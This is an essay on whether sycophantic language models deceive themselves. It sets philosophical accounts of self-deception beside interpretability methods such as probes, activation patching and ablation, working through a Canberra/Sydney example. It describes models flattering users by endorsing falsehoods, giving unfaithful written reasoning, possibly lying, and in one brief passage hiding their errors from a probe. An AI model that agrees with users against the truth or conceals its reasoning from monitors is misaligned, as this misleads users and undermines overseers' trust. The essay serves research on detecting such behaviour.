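# Intentional or merely motivated self-deception in language models: what the internal evidence shows

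## The two accounts of self-deception and the methods for looking inside a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the user first says that the capital is Sydney. In the second case, the model may have lost the correct answer during processing, or never worked it out with the user's remark in view. The correct answer may also have been present inside the model throughout, even though it gave the wrong one. These cases look alike from the outside because the reply is "Sydney" in each.

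Philosophers have long argued over a similar choice in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description of self-deception, in which a person, because of some motivation or emotion, seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence against it, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Almost everything beyond that is controversial. Two of the controversies bear on Canberra, namely whether self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves and whether they must believe the truth to do so.

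### Deceiving oneself on purpose

The traditional model treats self-deception as ordinary deception with one person in both roles. A liar believes something is false and intentionally gets somebody else to believe it. A self-deceiver, then, holds contradictory beliefs and intends to deceive herself. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman whose firm shows signs of failing and who takes out a loan, convinced that profits will come soon. On the traditional model, she believes the firm will fail, also believes it will not, and intentionally caused the second belief.

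This leads to two paradoxes. The static paradox is that she would have to believe something and its negation at the same time, in full awareness, which seems impossible. The dynamic paradox is that she would have to know what she was doing to carry out a plan to deceive herself, but a trick works only on someone who does not see through it. A minority of philosophers conclude that self-deception cannot happen, but most try to resolve the paradoxes.

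On the intentionalist account, self-deceivers intentionally bring about a belief that they know or believe to be false. To escape the paradoxes, its defenders separate the deceiver from the deceived. Some spread the process over time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an official destroys the records of her illegal conduct and plants false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. A year later she reads the forged evidence and believes it, without ever having held both beliefs at once. Others, such as Donald Davidson, divide the mind. His version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains it, distinguishes believing contradictory propositions (believing p, and also believing not-p) from believing a contradiction (believing "p and not-p"). A person can do the first without the second as long as something in her mind keeps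 the two beliefs apart.

Both repairs have problems. The forgetful official is an odd case, since much self-deception seems to happen immediately, as when an author reads an accurate rejection letter and remains sure that the paper is good. If the divided mind is taken literally, the deceiving part needs its own goal, its own grasp of the truth, a way to pass on misinformation and some knowledge of what the rest of the mind already believes. Mark Johnston, whom Van Leeuwen quotes, complained that this turns the self-deceiver into a victim of something like multiple personality. Some intentionalists, including William Talbott and José Luis Bermúdez, therefore hold that self-deception is intentional but doesn't require contradictory beliefs.

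Self-deceivers do seem to avoid the truth with some skill, which supports the account. Speaking for those who insist on the true belief, Van Leeuwen asks how the business woman knows to avoid her accountant if she does not believe at some level that the firm is going under. The reasoning is that someone who intentionally avoids a truth must keep representing it in order to know what to avoid. This truth-tracking requirement also gives researchers something to look for inside a machine.

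### Motivated bias without a plan

On the deflationary account, self-deception is false belief caused by motivated bias. It requires no intention to deceive and no contradictory belief. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Alfred Mele, notes in *Real Self-Deception* (1998) that "deceived" often means no more than "mistaken". He once unintentionally deceived his son in this weaker sense by telling him that his keys were on a desk, which Mele himself wrongly believed. An honest mistake like this differs from self-deception in its cause. For Mele, a self-deceived person's false belief is typically caused by wanting something to be true.

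He describes several ways that wanting something to be true can lead to believing it. Sid, who is in love with his classmate Roz, interprets her refusals as playing hard to get, and so treats evidence against his hope as evidence for it. Don decides that the referees who rejected his article missed a subtle point. Ann's attention drifts whenever she starts to think about her husband's affair. A historian who hopes that Plato shared her views searches the texts for passages that fit them and misses plain ones that do not. None of these people starts with the true belief and then tries to replace it.

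The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions that Mele takes to be jointly sufficient for entering self-deception, where S is the person and p is what S comes to believe:

1. The belief that p is false.
2. S treats data that bear on p, or seem to, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes S to acquire the belief, and does so by a normal route (a "nondeviant" one) and not through some freak chain of events.
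4. The data that S has at the time support not-p better than p.
5. While acquiring the belief, S is consciously of the view that p stands a significant chance of being false.
6. S acquires the belief through "reflective, critical reasoning", and is wrong to regard that reasoning as properly directed.

Mele added conditions 5 and 6 in 2012, in response to critics. One complaint was that the original four leave out the tension of real cases, such as the student who says she is doing well in biology but never opens an email from her teacher. Condition 5 adds this tension by requiring a suspicion, which is weaker than a belief, so the student can think there is a fair chance that she is failing and still believe that she is not. Another complaint was that somebody might satisfy the original conditions and cheerfully admit to ignoring unwelcome facts. Richard Holton called such a person wilfully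 ignorant rather than self-deceived, because she makes no mistake about herself. Condition 6 requires such a mistake. Together, the six conditions are enough for self-deception, but Mele does not claim that each is necessary. He says that condition 4 is not, because a biased search can leave people with evidence that does favour the false belief.

The two accounts disagree most about awareness. Davidson held that self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence is against them, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat it unfairly. Mele replies that this awareness isn't necessary. People overweight vivid examples and search for confirming instances even when they have no preference about what is true. Nobody explains these "cold" biases by an awareness of where the evidence points, and a desire can set off the same mechanisms.

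Bermúdez objects that if desire were enough, people would deceive themselves far more often than they do, and that an intention would explain why they do it about one thing and not another. Mele answers that how much evidence people need depends on the harm they would suffer from being wrong. The parents of an intelligence officer accused of treason would suffer badly if they wrongly believed him guilty, while the agents who work for him run a serious risk if they wrongly believe him innocent. So the parents need less evidence to be convinced of his innocence, even if they have no intention of deceiving themselves. Bermúdez replies that people in the parents' position still often accept the truth. The dispute seems unresolved, particularly as intentionalists also struggle to explain why the intention forms in some cases and not in others.

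In the Canberra example, on the deflationary account, the user's remark would bias how the model processes its stored information about Australia, so that it arrives at "Sydney". The correct answer would not need to remain anywhere in the model. On the intentionalist account, the model would use the correct answer to steer itself away from that answer. Both accounts end in a false belief, so a model that wrote "Sydney" while treating Canberra as the capital in the rest of its computation would be closer to flattering the user than to deceiving itself.

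Psychologists have looked for evidence of the hidden true belief in people. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played subjects recordings of voices and measured their skin responses. When a subject denied that a voice was her own but her skin reacted as it does to her own voice, they inferred that she believed both that the voice was hers and that it was not. Mele objected that the reaction might show only that she was sensitive to her own voice, not that she believed it was hers. The same objection applies to any attempt to infer a language model's beliefs from its internal activity.

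### Why sycophancy became the test case

Sycophancy in language models is, roughly, siding with the user at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to the Greek for "fig" and "show" and points out that its historical sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes human agency and motivation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which still suggests a motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, follows what it describes as the current convention of treating sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, without assuming intent, because most experiments cannot observe intent directly. It reports that 44 of the papers cover agreement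 with checkable falsehoods, the most studied variety.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gives a usable definition of factual sycophancy, which occurs when a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user appears to support it. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital no matter who asks is mistaken rather than sycophantic. The same answer would be sycophantic if the model gave it because the user had stated or implied it, but answered correctly without that influence.

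Such answers suit the dispute about self-deception unusually well, partly because they have a suspected motive. Developers commonly train assistants on human feedback. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies that the second model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement whether or not the user is right. The error would then have the kind of motive that both accounts require and an innocent mistake lacks. Shapira and colleagues argue instead that models give too much weight to claims in the conversation generally, and that approval has less to do with it.

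Experimenters also know the right answer beforehand, which they don't when the question is about politics or the quality of a poem. They can ask the same model the question twice, once alone (the neutral run) and once with the user's influence (the pressured run), with nothing carried over between runs. They can't do this with the businesswoman, because they can't question a version of her who never wanted the firm to succeed.

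The user can pressure the model with a stated opinion or with content-free pushback. With a stated opinion, the user names a wrong answer, such as "Sydney", which the model can then copy from the text. In one of the prompts that Sharma and colleagues used, the user says what they think the answer is and adds that they are really not sure. With content-free pushback, the user only doubts the model's answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This offers no rival answer and comes after the model has written "Canberra", so the correct answer is still in the conversation whatever happens to it inside the model.

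*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, raises the idea that language models might deceive themselves and discusses it separately from sycophancy. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the written steps sometimes leave out what actually drove the answer. Park and colleagues treated this unfaithful reasoning as a form of self-deception, though they wrote only that self-deception "may have begun to emerge" in it. An example would be a model that justified answering Sydney by the city's size and harbour and never mentioned the user's remark.

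Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They chose this definition so that a system could meet it without literally having beliefs or goals, so their label does not favour either account. They also acknowledge that some readers will deny that a sycophantic or rationalising model deceives, since it may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs. Choosing between the two accounts requires looking at what the model computes.

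### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model runs entirely on arithmetic, and a researcher with access to the model can record and overwrite the numbers it uses. The model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers, often several dozen, then update these lists in turn. The lists make up the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for recording and overwriting these numbers, describes the residual stream as a shared state that the model's components read from and write back to.

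Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. For example, while the model processes the end of the user's question, one head might bring forward information from the word "Australia" and another from the word "Sydney" in the user's remark. MLP blocks transform the list at a single position, and researchers often credit them with recalling facts, such as that the capital of Australia is Canberra.

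After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score usually comes next. If x is the starting list and successive components add c₁, c₂ and so on, the final list is h = x + c₁ + c₂ + …, and the scores are U·h, where U is the final matrix (ignoring a rescaling step just before it). Because h is a sum, a researcher can also calculate how much a single head added to the scores for "Sydney" and "Canberra". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this direct logit attribution.

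A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off this internal activity. To build one for truth, the researcher feeds the model many statements with known labels, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", records the list h at a chosen layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The researcher can then apply the same formula to the claim about Sydney at the moment the model agrees with it. A probe tests whether information is present in an easily readable form. High accuracy means that the information is "linearly accessible", in the terms of *Through the Bottleneck* (2026). It does not show that the model uses the information, which is the same objection Mele raised about skin responses.

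A probe can also detect the wrong property. In neutral runs the model mostly gives the true answer, so a probe could do well by detecting either a truth signal or an answer signal. A truth signal is internal activity that distinguishes true claims from false ones, whatever the model goes on to say. An answer signal is activity that indicates which answer the model is about to give. The pressured run can show which one the probe detects, because when the model is about to write "Sydney", an answer signal points to Sydney but a truth signal still points to Canberra.

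The logit lens needs no training. It applies the final matrix U to the residual stream at a middle layer and reads off a provisional answer, the word that would win if the later layers contributed nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the tokens at that stage as ones the model is "considering", but the first description is safer. If "Canberra" led from layer 16 to layer 24 in a pressured run of a 32-layer model and "Sydney" led from there on, that would suggest that the model worked out the correct answer and that something in the last layers displaced it. If "Sydney" led from the start, there would be no sign that the model had worked out "Canberra". The lens therefore picks up an answer signal, which shows which answer is ahead at a given depth. Failing to find "Canberra" proves little, since a middle layer may carry it in a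 form that U, built for the last layer, does not translate.

### Changing the activity to find causes

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves the activity from the Louvre run, then uses it to replace the activity at one chosen place in the Colosseum run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that place carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

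For Canberra the researcher would save the neutral run, start the pressured run and overwrite, say, the residual stream at layer 20 in the last position. The usual measure is the gap D between the score for "Canberra" and the score for "Sydney". Comparing the patched run with the two untouched ones gives the share of the gap that the patch restores:

(D patched − D pressured) / (D neutral − D pressured)

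A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the correct answer. Repeating the patch at each layer, position and head maps where the user's remark takes effect.

Patching tests a different causal claim depending on the direction of copying. Copying neutral activity into the pressured run shows what is sufficient to restore "Canberra", while copying pressured activity into the neutral run shows what "Canberra" depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose that two heads both copy "Sydney" from the user's remark and that either is enough to change the answer. Patching one of them in the pressured run changes nothing, because the other still copies "Sydney", and the researcher might wrongly dismiss both. Patching either one in the neutral run changes the answer, which reveals that head's role. Results from late layers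 also need careful interpretation, because activity copied from a late layer already reflects the computation of every earlier layer in the neutral run. It can therefore restore the answer without showing where the pressured run went wrong.

The choice of prompts also limits the result, because patching traces only the differences between them. If one prompt gives no opinion and the other includes "I think it's Sydney", the result mixes the effect of stating any opinion with the effect of the city named. Comparing "I think it's Sydney" with "I think it's Canberra" isolates the effect of the city. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's general caution that a patching result is evidence of a causal contribution under a specified set-up, not a complete explanation of how the model works.

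Ablation removes a component, or a direction in the residual stream, to see what depends on it. The simplest version sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which Heimersheim and Nanda think is slightly more principled because there is no reason to treat zero as neutral. To remove a direction d of unit length, such as one found by a truth probe, the researcher replaces the activation h with h − (h·d)d, which leaves nothing along d. Comparing how often the model agrees about Sydney before and after the removal indicates what the signal along d contributed.

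Ablation therefore tests whether the behaviour needs a component, but it is less precise than patching. Activity in the Colosseum sentence encodes that the text is English, that it states a fact and that it concerns a particular landmark, and deleting a component disrupts whatever part of this information it carried. A head that copies "Sydney" from the user's remark may also copy other useful words, so a model without it may stop agreeing with the user only because it has lost those words. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because other components sometimes take over part of the missing head's work.

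## What each account predicts about the truth inside a model

Probes, patching and ablation can show whether a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital still represents the correct answer, Canberra, and what that representation does. Whether such a result bears on self-deception depends on an older argument that people who avoid a truth on purpose must retain it. That argument needs more premises than its short versions include, and some philosophers who think self-deception is intentional reject its conclusion.

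### The argument for the truth-tracking requirement

The best-known version of this idea is Jean-Paul Sartre's discussion of bad faith, roughly a lie that a person tells herself, in *Being and Nothingness*. He argues that, as the deceiver, she must know the truth exactly to hide it from herself so carefully. He makes a similar objection to Freud's "censor", the part of the mind that supposedly keeps painful thoughts out of consciousness, because it would have to know which thoughts to keep out.

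Davidson's essay "Deception and Division" gives a different account of the truth's role in self-deception, which Baghramian and Nicholson break into three steps in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*. First, the businesswoman with the failing firm has evidence that makes her believe the firm is more likely to fail than to survive. Second, this belief, or the thought that she ought rationally to hold it, motivates her to intentionally do something that will make her believe the opposite. Third, the belief that the firm will fail must exist alongside the belief that it will not, because Davidson thinks the intention both produces and sustains the false belief.

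For Davidson, the self-deceiver's motive comes from recognising the truth. She can't intend to acquire a false belief unless she recognises it as false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and she wouldn't want to acquire it if she saw no evidence against it. For Sartre, she uses the truth more as a guide to where not to look.

The philosophers Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett argue that such guidance could work without the self-deceiver noticing. Some psychological research suggests that people can pursue a goal unconsciously and still adjust to changing circumstances. A self-deceiver might do the same, keeping the beliefs she needs to evade new evidence as it appears. The research is controversial, and the philosopher Doody doubts that it applies to self-deception.

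Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-deceiver avoids the truth selectively and flexibly. The businesswoman avoids her accountant but not her dentist, and if the accountant writes instead of calling, she leaves the letter unopened.
2. She does this intentionally, in order to go on believing that the firm will survive.
3. To carry out an intention to avoid something, she has to recognise it when it turns up, including in forms that she has not met before.
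4. She can recognise what to avoid only by representing the truth, here that the firm is failing.
5. New evidence can turn up at any time, so she needs this representation for as long as she goes on avoiding the truth.

It follows that she must represent the truth while she holds the false belief, though not that she must be conscious of it.

Deflationists object to the premise about intention. Mele grants that biased thinking can be sophisticated and purposeful, but denies that it needs an intention to guide it. One could also accept that premise but doubt that only the truth can guide avoidance. In an example of Mele's, Beth is a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She intentionally lingers over photographs of the two of them playing, and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She may end up believing, falsely, that he cared for her more than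 for anyone else. She can pick out the memories to avoid by how unpleasant they are, without representing the proposition that he did not care for her most. A defender of the requirement could answer that the memories hurt because of what they imply, which she must therefore grasp at some level. That is possible, but being left behind is unpleasant regardless of what it implies.

A language model may not need to track the truth to agree with a user. When the user states an opinion, the model can copy "Sydney" from the user's remark without having to avoid any other answer. When the user expresses doubt without giving a reason or another answer, the model only has to avoid the answer it has already written, which it can do whether or not that answer is true. An experimenter could check this by writing a wrong first answer into the conversation as the model's own and then doubting it. If the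 model abandoned wrong answers as readily as right ones, it would be responding to the doubt, and a truth signal wouldn't be needed to explain its behaviour. The model therefore needs to track the truth only when it avoids an answer because that answer is true, and most agreement with users could arise without this.

### Intention without lasting knowledge, and knowledge without intention

Whether self-deception is intentional is a separate question from whether self-deceivers know the truth at some level, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Departing from Interpersonal Models and Related Issues* points out. Philosophers have defended every combination of answers. Davidson answers yes to both, and Mele answers no to both for ordinary cases. The positions that answer yes to only one are the ones that complicate the search for a truth signal.

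Roy Sorensen and José Luis Bermúdez hold that self-deceivers can intend to deceive themselves and lose their knowledge of the truth along the way. Sorensen describes self-deception as a complex event spread over time, which seems paradoxical only if someone mistakes a part of it for the whole. Even Mele accepts that someone could deceive herself as the official with the forged diary does, though he thinks such cases are far from ordinary self-deception. Sometimes the self-deceiver can even remember the plan. An atheist who sets out to believe in God because it seems the best bet may later remember doing so and conclude that grace led her to the truth indirectly. In either case, the whole process is intentional, but an observer who looked for the true belief at the end would not find it.

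Bermúdez goes further and distinguishes three intentions, which Danesh (2025) lists in *Inconsistent Beliefs and Electrophysiological Skin Responses*. A person might believe that something is false and intend to acquire that false belief. Or she might believe that it is false and intend to acquire the belief without aiming at its falsehood, much as someone who walks across a lawn knows that she will crush insects but intends only to walk. Or she might simply intend to acquire the belief, whether or not it is true. This last possibility drops the usual intentionalist claim that self-deceivers know or believe their new belief to be false, so no discovery about a truth signal could count against it.

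Kent Bach and Mark Johnston take the opposite mixed position, in which the self-deceiver believes the truth but does not intend to deceive herself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Allison believes that her daughter has learning difficulties and wishes it were not so, which moves her to avoid the thought and believe the opposite. Her belief in the truth helps cause her self-deception, much as it does in Davidson's account. Someone who could look inside her would find a truth she was avoiding, but would be wrong to infer that she intended to deceive herself.

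Anyone who thinks the truth stays in the mind also has to explain how it can go unnoticed and still have effects. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin suggests that an inaccessible belief can help produce and maintain an accessible one that contradicts it. Baghramian and Nicholson reply that it is unclear how a belief could be truly inaccessible and yet influence a person's judgements. This question is hard to settle in people but fairly ordinary in a neural network. A truth signal in the middle layers can change what later layers compute without showing up in the text, and researchers can measure the change by ablating the signal.

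### Four things that can happen to the correct answer

The same denial can have many causes. *The Irrational Project* (Griffioen, 2010) describes Parker, an imagined neurologist who specialises in Parkinson's disease and has begun to shuffle, stumble and shake. The disease runs in his family, yet he tells his colleagues that the cause is stress at work. He may have failed to treat his symptoms as evidence, or failed to see what they point to. A wish to be well may have biased his judgement, or he may have misled himself on purpose. He may even believe that he is ill and be mistaken about what he believes.

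A model that writes "Sydney" is in a similar position, except that researchers can follow the correct answer through it. There are four main patterns for a sycophantic answer, all of them in the pressured run:

- Truth not retrieved: the model never works out "Canberra". The user's remark changes the processing early enough that the model does not look up the capital as it would in the neutral run.
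- Truth replaced: the model works out "Canberra" and then loses it. A probe that reads truth finds the correct answer in the middle layers, for example, but not in the later ones.
- Truth outweighed: the truth signal persists and pulls towards "Canberra", but the user's remark pulls harder towards "Sydney".
- Truth-guided avoidance: the truth signal persists, and the model uses it to steer away from "Canberra".

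One model could show different patterns on different questions, so an average over thousands of questions might not match any pattern well. The table applies the philosophers' conditions to each pattern. The philosophers were not writing about language models, so some entries are interpretations. "Predicts" means that the pattern should appear in the account's typical cases, "allows" means that the pattern is compatible with the account, and "excludes" means that a case with the pattern would not be the kind of self-deception the account describes.

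| Pattern | Intentional, with lasting knowledge (Davidson) | Intentional, spread over time (Sorensen, Bermúdez) | Deflationary (Mele) | Unintentional, with contradictory beliefs (Bach, Johnston) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth not retrieved | Excludes | Excludes, unless the model represented the truth before this run | Predicts | Excludes |
| Truth replaced | Excludes | Predicts | Allows | Excludes |
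| Truth outweighed | Excludes, because the truth does not motivate the error | Allows, if an earlier intention set up the stronger influence | Allows, for instance as a lingering suspicion | Excludes, because the truth prompts no avoidance |
| Truth-guided avoidance | Predicts | Allows, early in the process | Allows, but as an exception | Predicts |

Mele's entry under "truth not retrieved" is based on his description of ordinary cases, in which treating the evidence in a biased way leads a person to the false belief and keeps them from forming the true one. The column for Sorensen and Bermúdez covers only the versions in which the self-deceiver starts out knowing or believing the truth.

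Mele's column rules nothing out, because he argues only that self-deception does not require the true belief, not that the belief must be absent. His account is therefore difficult to refute with a probe, and most findings can support it only a little, since it would have been compatible with nearly any result. Davidson's account makes riskier predictions and gives researchers more to test. Only truth-guided avoidance would meet his conditions, and even that would not rule out Bach and Johnston's explanation.

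### What happened when psychologists looked for the hidden belief

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people. In *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) set four conditions for self-deception: the person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They tested whether mistakes about recorded voices met these conditions in two experiments with 60 undergraduates each.

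In the first experiment, some students misidentified a voice while their skin responded as if they had recognised it. Other measures indicated that they were unaware of their mistakes, and correlations suggested that the mistakes were motivated. In the second experiment, Gur and Sackeim manipulated the motive by having students succeed or fail beforehand. They expected people who had just failed to want to avoid themselves. As predicted, the failure group more often failed to recognise their own voices. The success group made more mistakes about other people's voices, which Danesh describes as taking a stranger's voice for their own.

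An experiment on a language model would need a design close to this one, with a spoken answer, a separate measure of what the speaker has registered, and a change in the motive. The separate measure is the weakest part, because, as Mele objects, the skin may react at a lower threshold than belief does. Two other psychologists, Douglas and Gibbins, found similar results when people heard the voices of acquaintances. The skin response might therefore indicate only that a voice was familiar, and a person can believe without contradiction that a voice is familiar and is not their own. In *Voice Recognition and Self-Deception* (1985), Douglas and Gibbins repeated their view that the data do not require any process of self-deception. Danesh reaches a similar conclusion, finding faults in the method, the interpretation and the concepts.

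A probe could go wrong in much the same way. "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" often appear together in text, and a probe might respond to that pairing regardless of what the model treats as true.

PsyPost's *Your Body Exhibits Subtle Physiological Changes When You Engage in Self-Deception* describes a newer study in which sweat-gland activity rose sharply during deliberate deception and stayed low during truth-telling. When participants were uncertain how well they had really performed, their readings fell in between. The article presents this as evidence that traces of deception remain at an unconscious level, but it would also fit a mere suspicion, which Mele's account allows. An intermediate reading from a truth probe would be ambiguous for the same reason.

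Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, relied on behavior rather than a bodily measure. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, exercise, and then repeat the immersion. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought the study concerned temperature and heart rate. Before the second immersion, the experimenters told one group that people with the better of two heart types could tolerate more cold water after exercise, and told another group the opposite. Holding an arm in water cannot change a person's heart type, but the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they believed indicated a better heart. Afterwards, 29 of the 38 denied having changed their times on purpose, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception in Psychology* (2023). The other nine admitted it only indirectly,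 many by claiming that the water's temperature had changed.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance, and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that the students tried, that they had a motive and that most of the denials were sincere. But he argues that their behavior can be explained by their belief that a longer or shorter time in the cold water would indicate a healthy heart, without a further belief that they were acting on it. He compares them with a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but who thinks her only reason is an interest in law and does not believe, at any level, that she is acting on the other motive. Such a mistake would be easy to make about cold water because, as Quattrone and Tversky themselves suggest, most people think they have no voluntary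 control over their pain threshold.

The hidden belief in the voice study is about the world (whose voice it is), while the one in the cold-water study is about the person's own behaviour. A model could likewise represent that Canberra is Australia's capital without representing that it is deferring to the user, so a probe for one would provide little evidence about the other.

The biologist Robert Trivers offered a reason to expect hidden beliefs. He accepted Gur and Sackeim's conditions and proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, since someone who is not conscious of lying does not sweat or stammer. Mele points out that this fits his own account better. An unconscious true belief might still produce telltale signs, as the skin responses supposedly did, but a person who never formed the true belief would have nothing to give away. Likewise, a model under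 pressure to hide its errors from a probe would do so best if it did not represent the truth at all.

### Why a missing signal is stronger evidence than a present one

Both studies tried to support a demanding account by finding the truth inside the self-deceiver. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because motivated bias can also leave the truth in place. A failure to find it would be more informative, at least about accounts that require the truth to persist.

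An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose researchers apply a probe to a model as it agrees with a false claim. If the model is deceiving itself intentionally, in Davidson's sense, the probability that they can read the truth might be 0.9, rather than 1, because a probe can miss a signal that exists. If the error comes from motivated bias, the probability might be 0.6, because bias sometimes removes the truth and sometimes only overrides it.

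If a probe finds the truth inside the model, the result favours intentionalism by 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1; if it does not, the result favours deflationism by 0.4 to 0.1, or 4 to 1. Someone who first thought the two accounts equally likely would put intentionalism at 60% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one. Three positive results from independent tests would together favour intentionalism by about 3.4 to 1, which is still weaker evidence than a single negative result. Three questions put to the same model with the same probe would not be independent, so they would add less than that.

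A negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one only if the probe is good. If the probability of finding the truth is a on the intentionalist account and b on the deflationary account, with a greater than b, then a positive result favours intentionalism by a/b and a negative result favours deflationism by (1 − b)/(1 − a). The second ratio is larger only when a + b is greater than 1. If a poor probe lowered the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2, a positive result would favour intentionalism by 2 to 1, and a negative one would favour deflationism by only about 1.3 to 1.

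Before researchers draw much from a probe's failure to find the truth, they need to show that the probe can find it when it is there. Success in neutral runs is some evidence of this. Pressured runs in which the model resists the user and answers correctly would be a better test, because they contain the same kind of remark that might have disturbed the probe. A negative result also does little to count against the version of intentionalism in which self-deception is spread over time, unless the researchers probed early enough to detect the truth before the model lost it.

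The calculation leaves out the possibility that the model is lying to the user without deceiving itself. A liar needs the truth roughly as much as an intentional self-deceiver does. If the probe has a 0.9 probability of reading the truth in both cases, a positive result favours neither explanation, however accurate the probe is. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine what the model does with the false answer.

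### Whether the model accepts the false answer

Acceptance means that the model treats the false answer as true in its further processing, rather than only saying it. A simple test is to ask a follow-up question whose answer depends on the disputed claim. For example, a model that has just agreed that Sydney is Australia's capital could be asked which state or territory contains the capital. It should answer New South Wales if it has accepted the claim, and the Australian Capital Territory if it has retained the truth.

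An inconsistent answer is decent evidence that the model has not accepted the user's claim. A consistent answer is weaker evidence that it has, because a competent liar is also consistent, and a model can go along with a premise as a reader does with a novel. Follow-up questions are more useful when they do not obviously relate to the user's remark. Internal evidence would be better still. For example, researchers can ask the model to estimate the travel time from the capital to Melbourne and try to find out whether it calculates from Sydney or Canberra. They can patch in activity from a run about a different city and see whether the estimate changes accordingly. If the model calculated from Canberra and then adjusted its reply to suit the user, it would be pretending to accept the claim.

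Quattrone and Tversky asked their students a follow-up question, whether they believed they had a healthy heart. According to Exploring Your Mind, a popular psychology site, 60% of the 29 deniers said yes. The others denied the effort but did not accept the conclusion it was meant to support.

People often seem to accept a welcome belief only partially. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who says she does not have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters that hint at a departure. Some philosophers conclude that such people do not hold the welcome belief. Robert Audi says they sincerely avow it, Tamar Gendler says they pretend, and Funkhouser thinks they falsely believe that they believe it. Kevin Lynch objects that someone who knows the truth and only says or pretends otherwise hardly seems deceived. Mele thinks Androvna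 may believe she is well while also thinking there is a significant chance she is not.

On Mele's reading, a few answers consistent with Canberra being the capital would not show that the model had rejected Sydney. Researchers would need to ask many follow-up questions and count how many answers fit each city.

### Which way the answer moves when the truth is gone

A persistent truth signal can push the model towards the correct answer or help the model avoid it, and a probe gives the same reading in both cases. Ablating the signal can distinguish them, because correct answers should become less frequent in the first case and more frequent in the second.

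D is the score for "Canberra" minus the score for "Sydney", so the model answers "Sydney" when D is negative. If truth is outweighed, the truth signal raises D but the user's remark lowers it by more. For example, again with invented numbers, if the signal adds 2 and the remark subtracts 3, D is −1 and the model agrees with the user. Removing the truth signal lowers D to −3. Over many questions, removing it should make the model agree with users more often, because it will also agree in cases where the signal had been just strong enough to keep D positive.

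Now suppose the truth signal triggers avoidance and subtracts 2 from D, while everything else in the model favours "Canberra" by 1. D is again −1, and a user would see no difference from the previous case. But removing the signal raises D to 1, and the model answers correctly. This is truth-guided avoidance, and removing the signal should weaken it over many questions.

Real results would be less tidy. Removing the truth signal may also remove what the model needs to answer "Canberra", so it might still answer "Sydney" because no other city appears in the conversation. The model's avoidance of the truth would have weakened, but its answers might not be much better. The change would be easier to see on questions with two options where the user only expresses doubt. A model that guesses is right about half the time on these questions. A model that uses the truth signal to avoid the correct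 answer can do much worse, and its accuracy should rise back towards half when the signal is removed.

Researchers can also strengthen the truth signal, which removes no information. A stronger signal should reduce agreement if the truth is outweighed and increase it if the truth guides avoidance. When they remove the signal, researchers would also want to remove an unrelated direction of similar size, to check whether general damage explains the change. If removing the truth signal changes nothing, the signal may be present but unused, as a skin response may be in a person, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

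The test depends on the probe finding a direction that represents truth. If the probe has instead found a signal for the answer "Canberra", removing that direction will lower the score for "Canberra" almost by definition. The result would then look as if the model represented the truth but something else outweighed it, even if the model didn't represent which claim was true.

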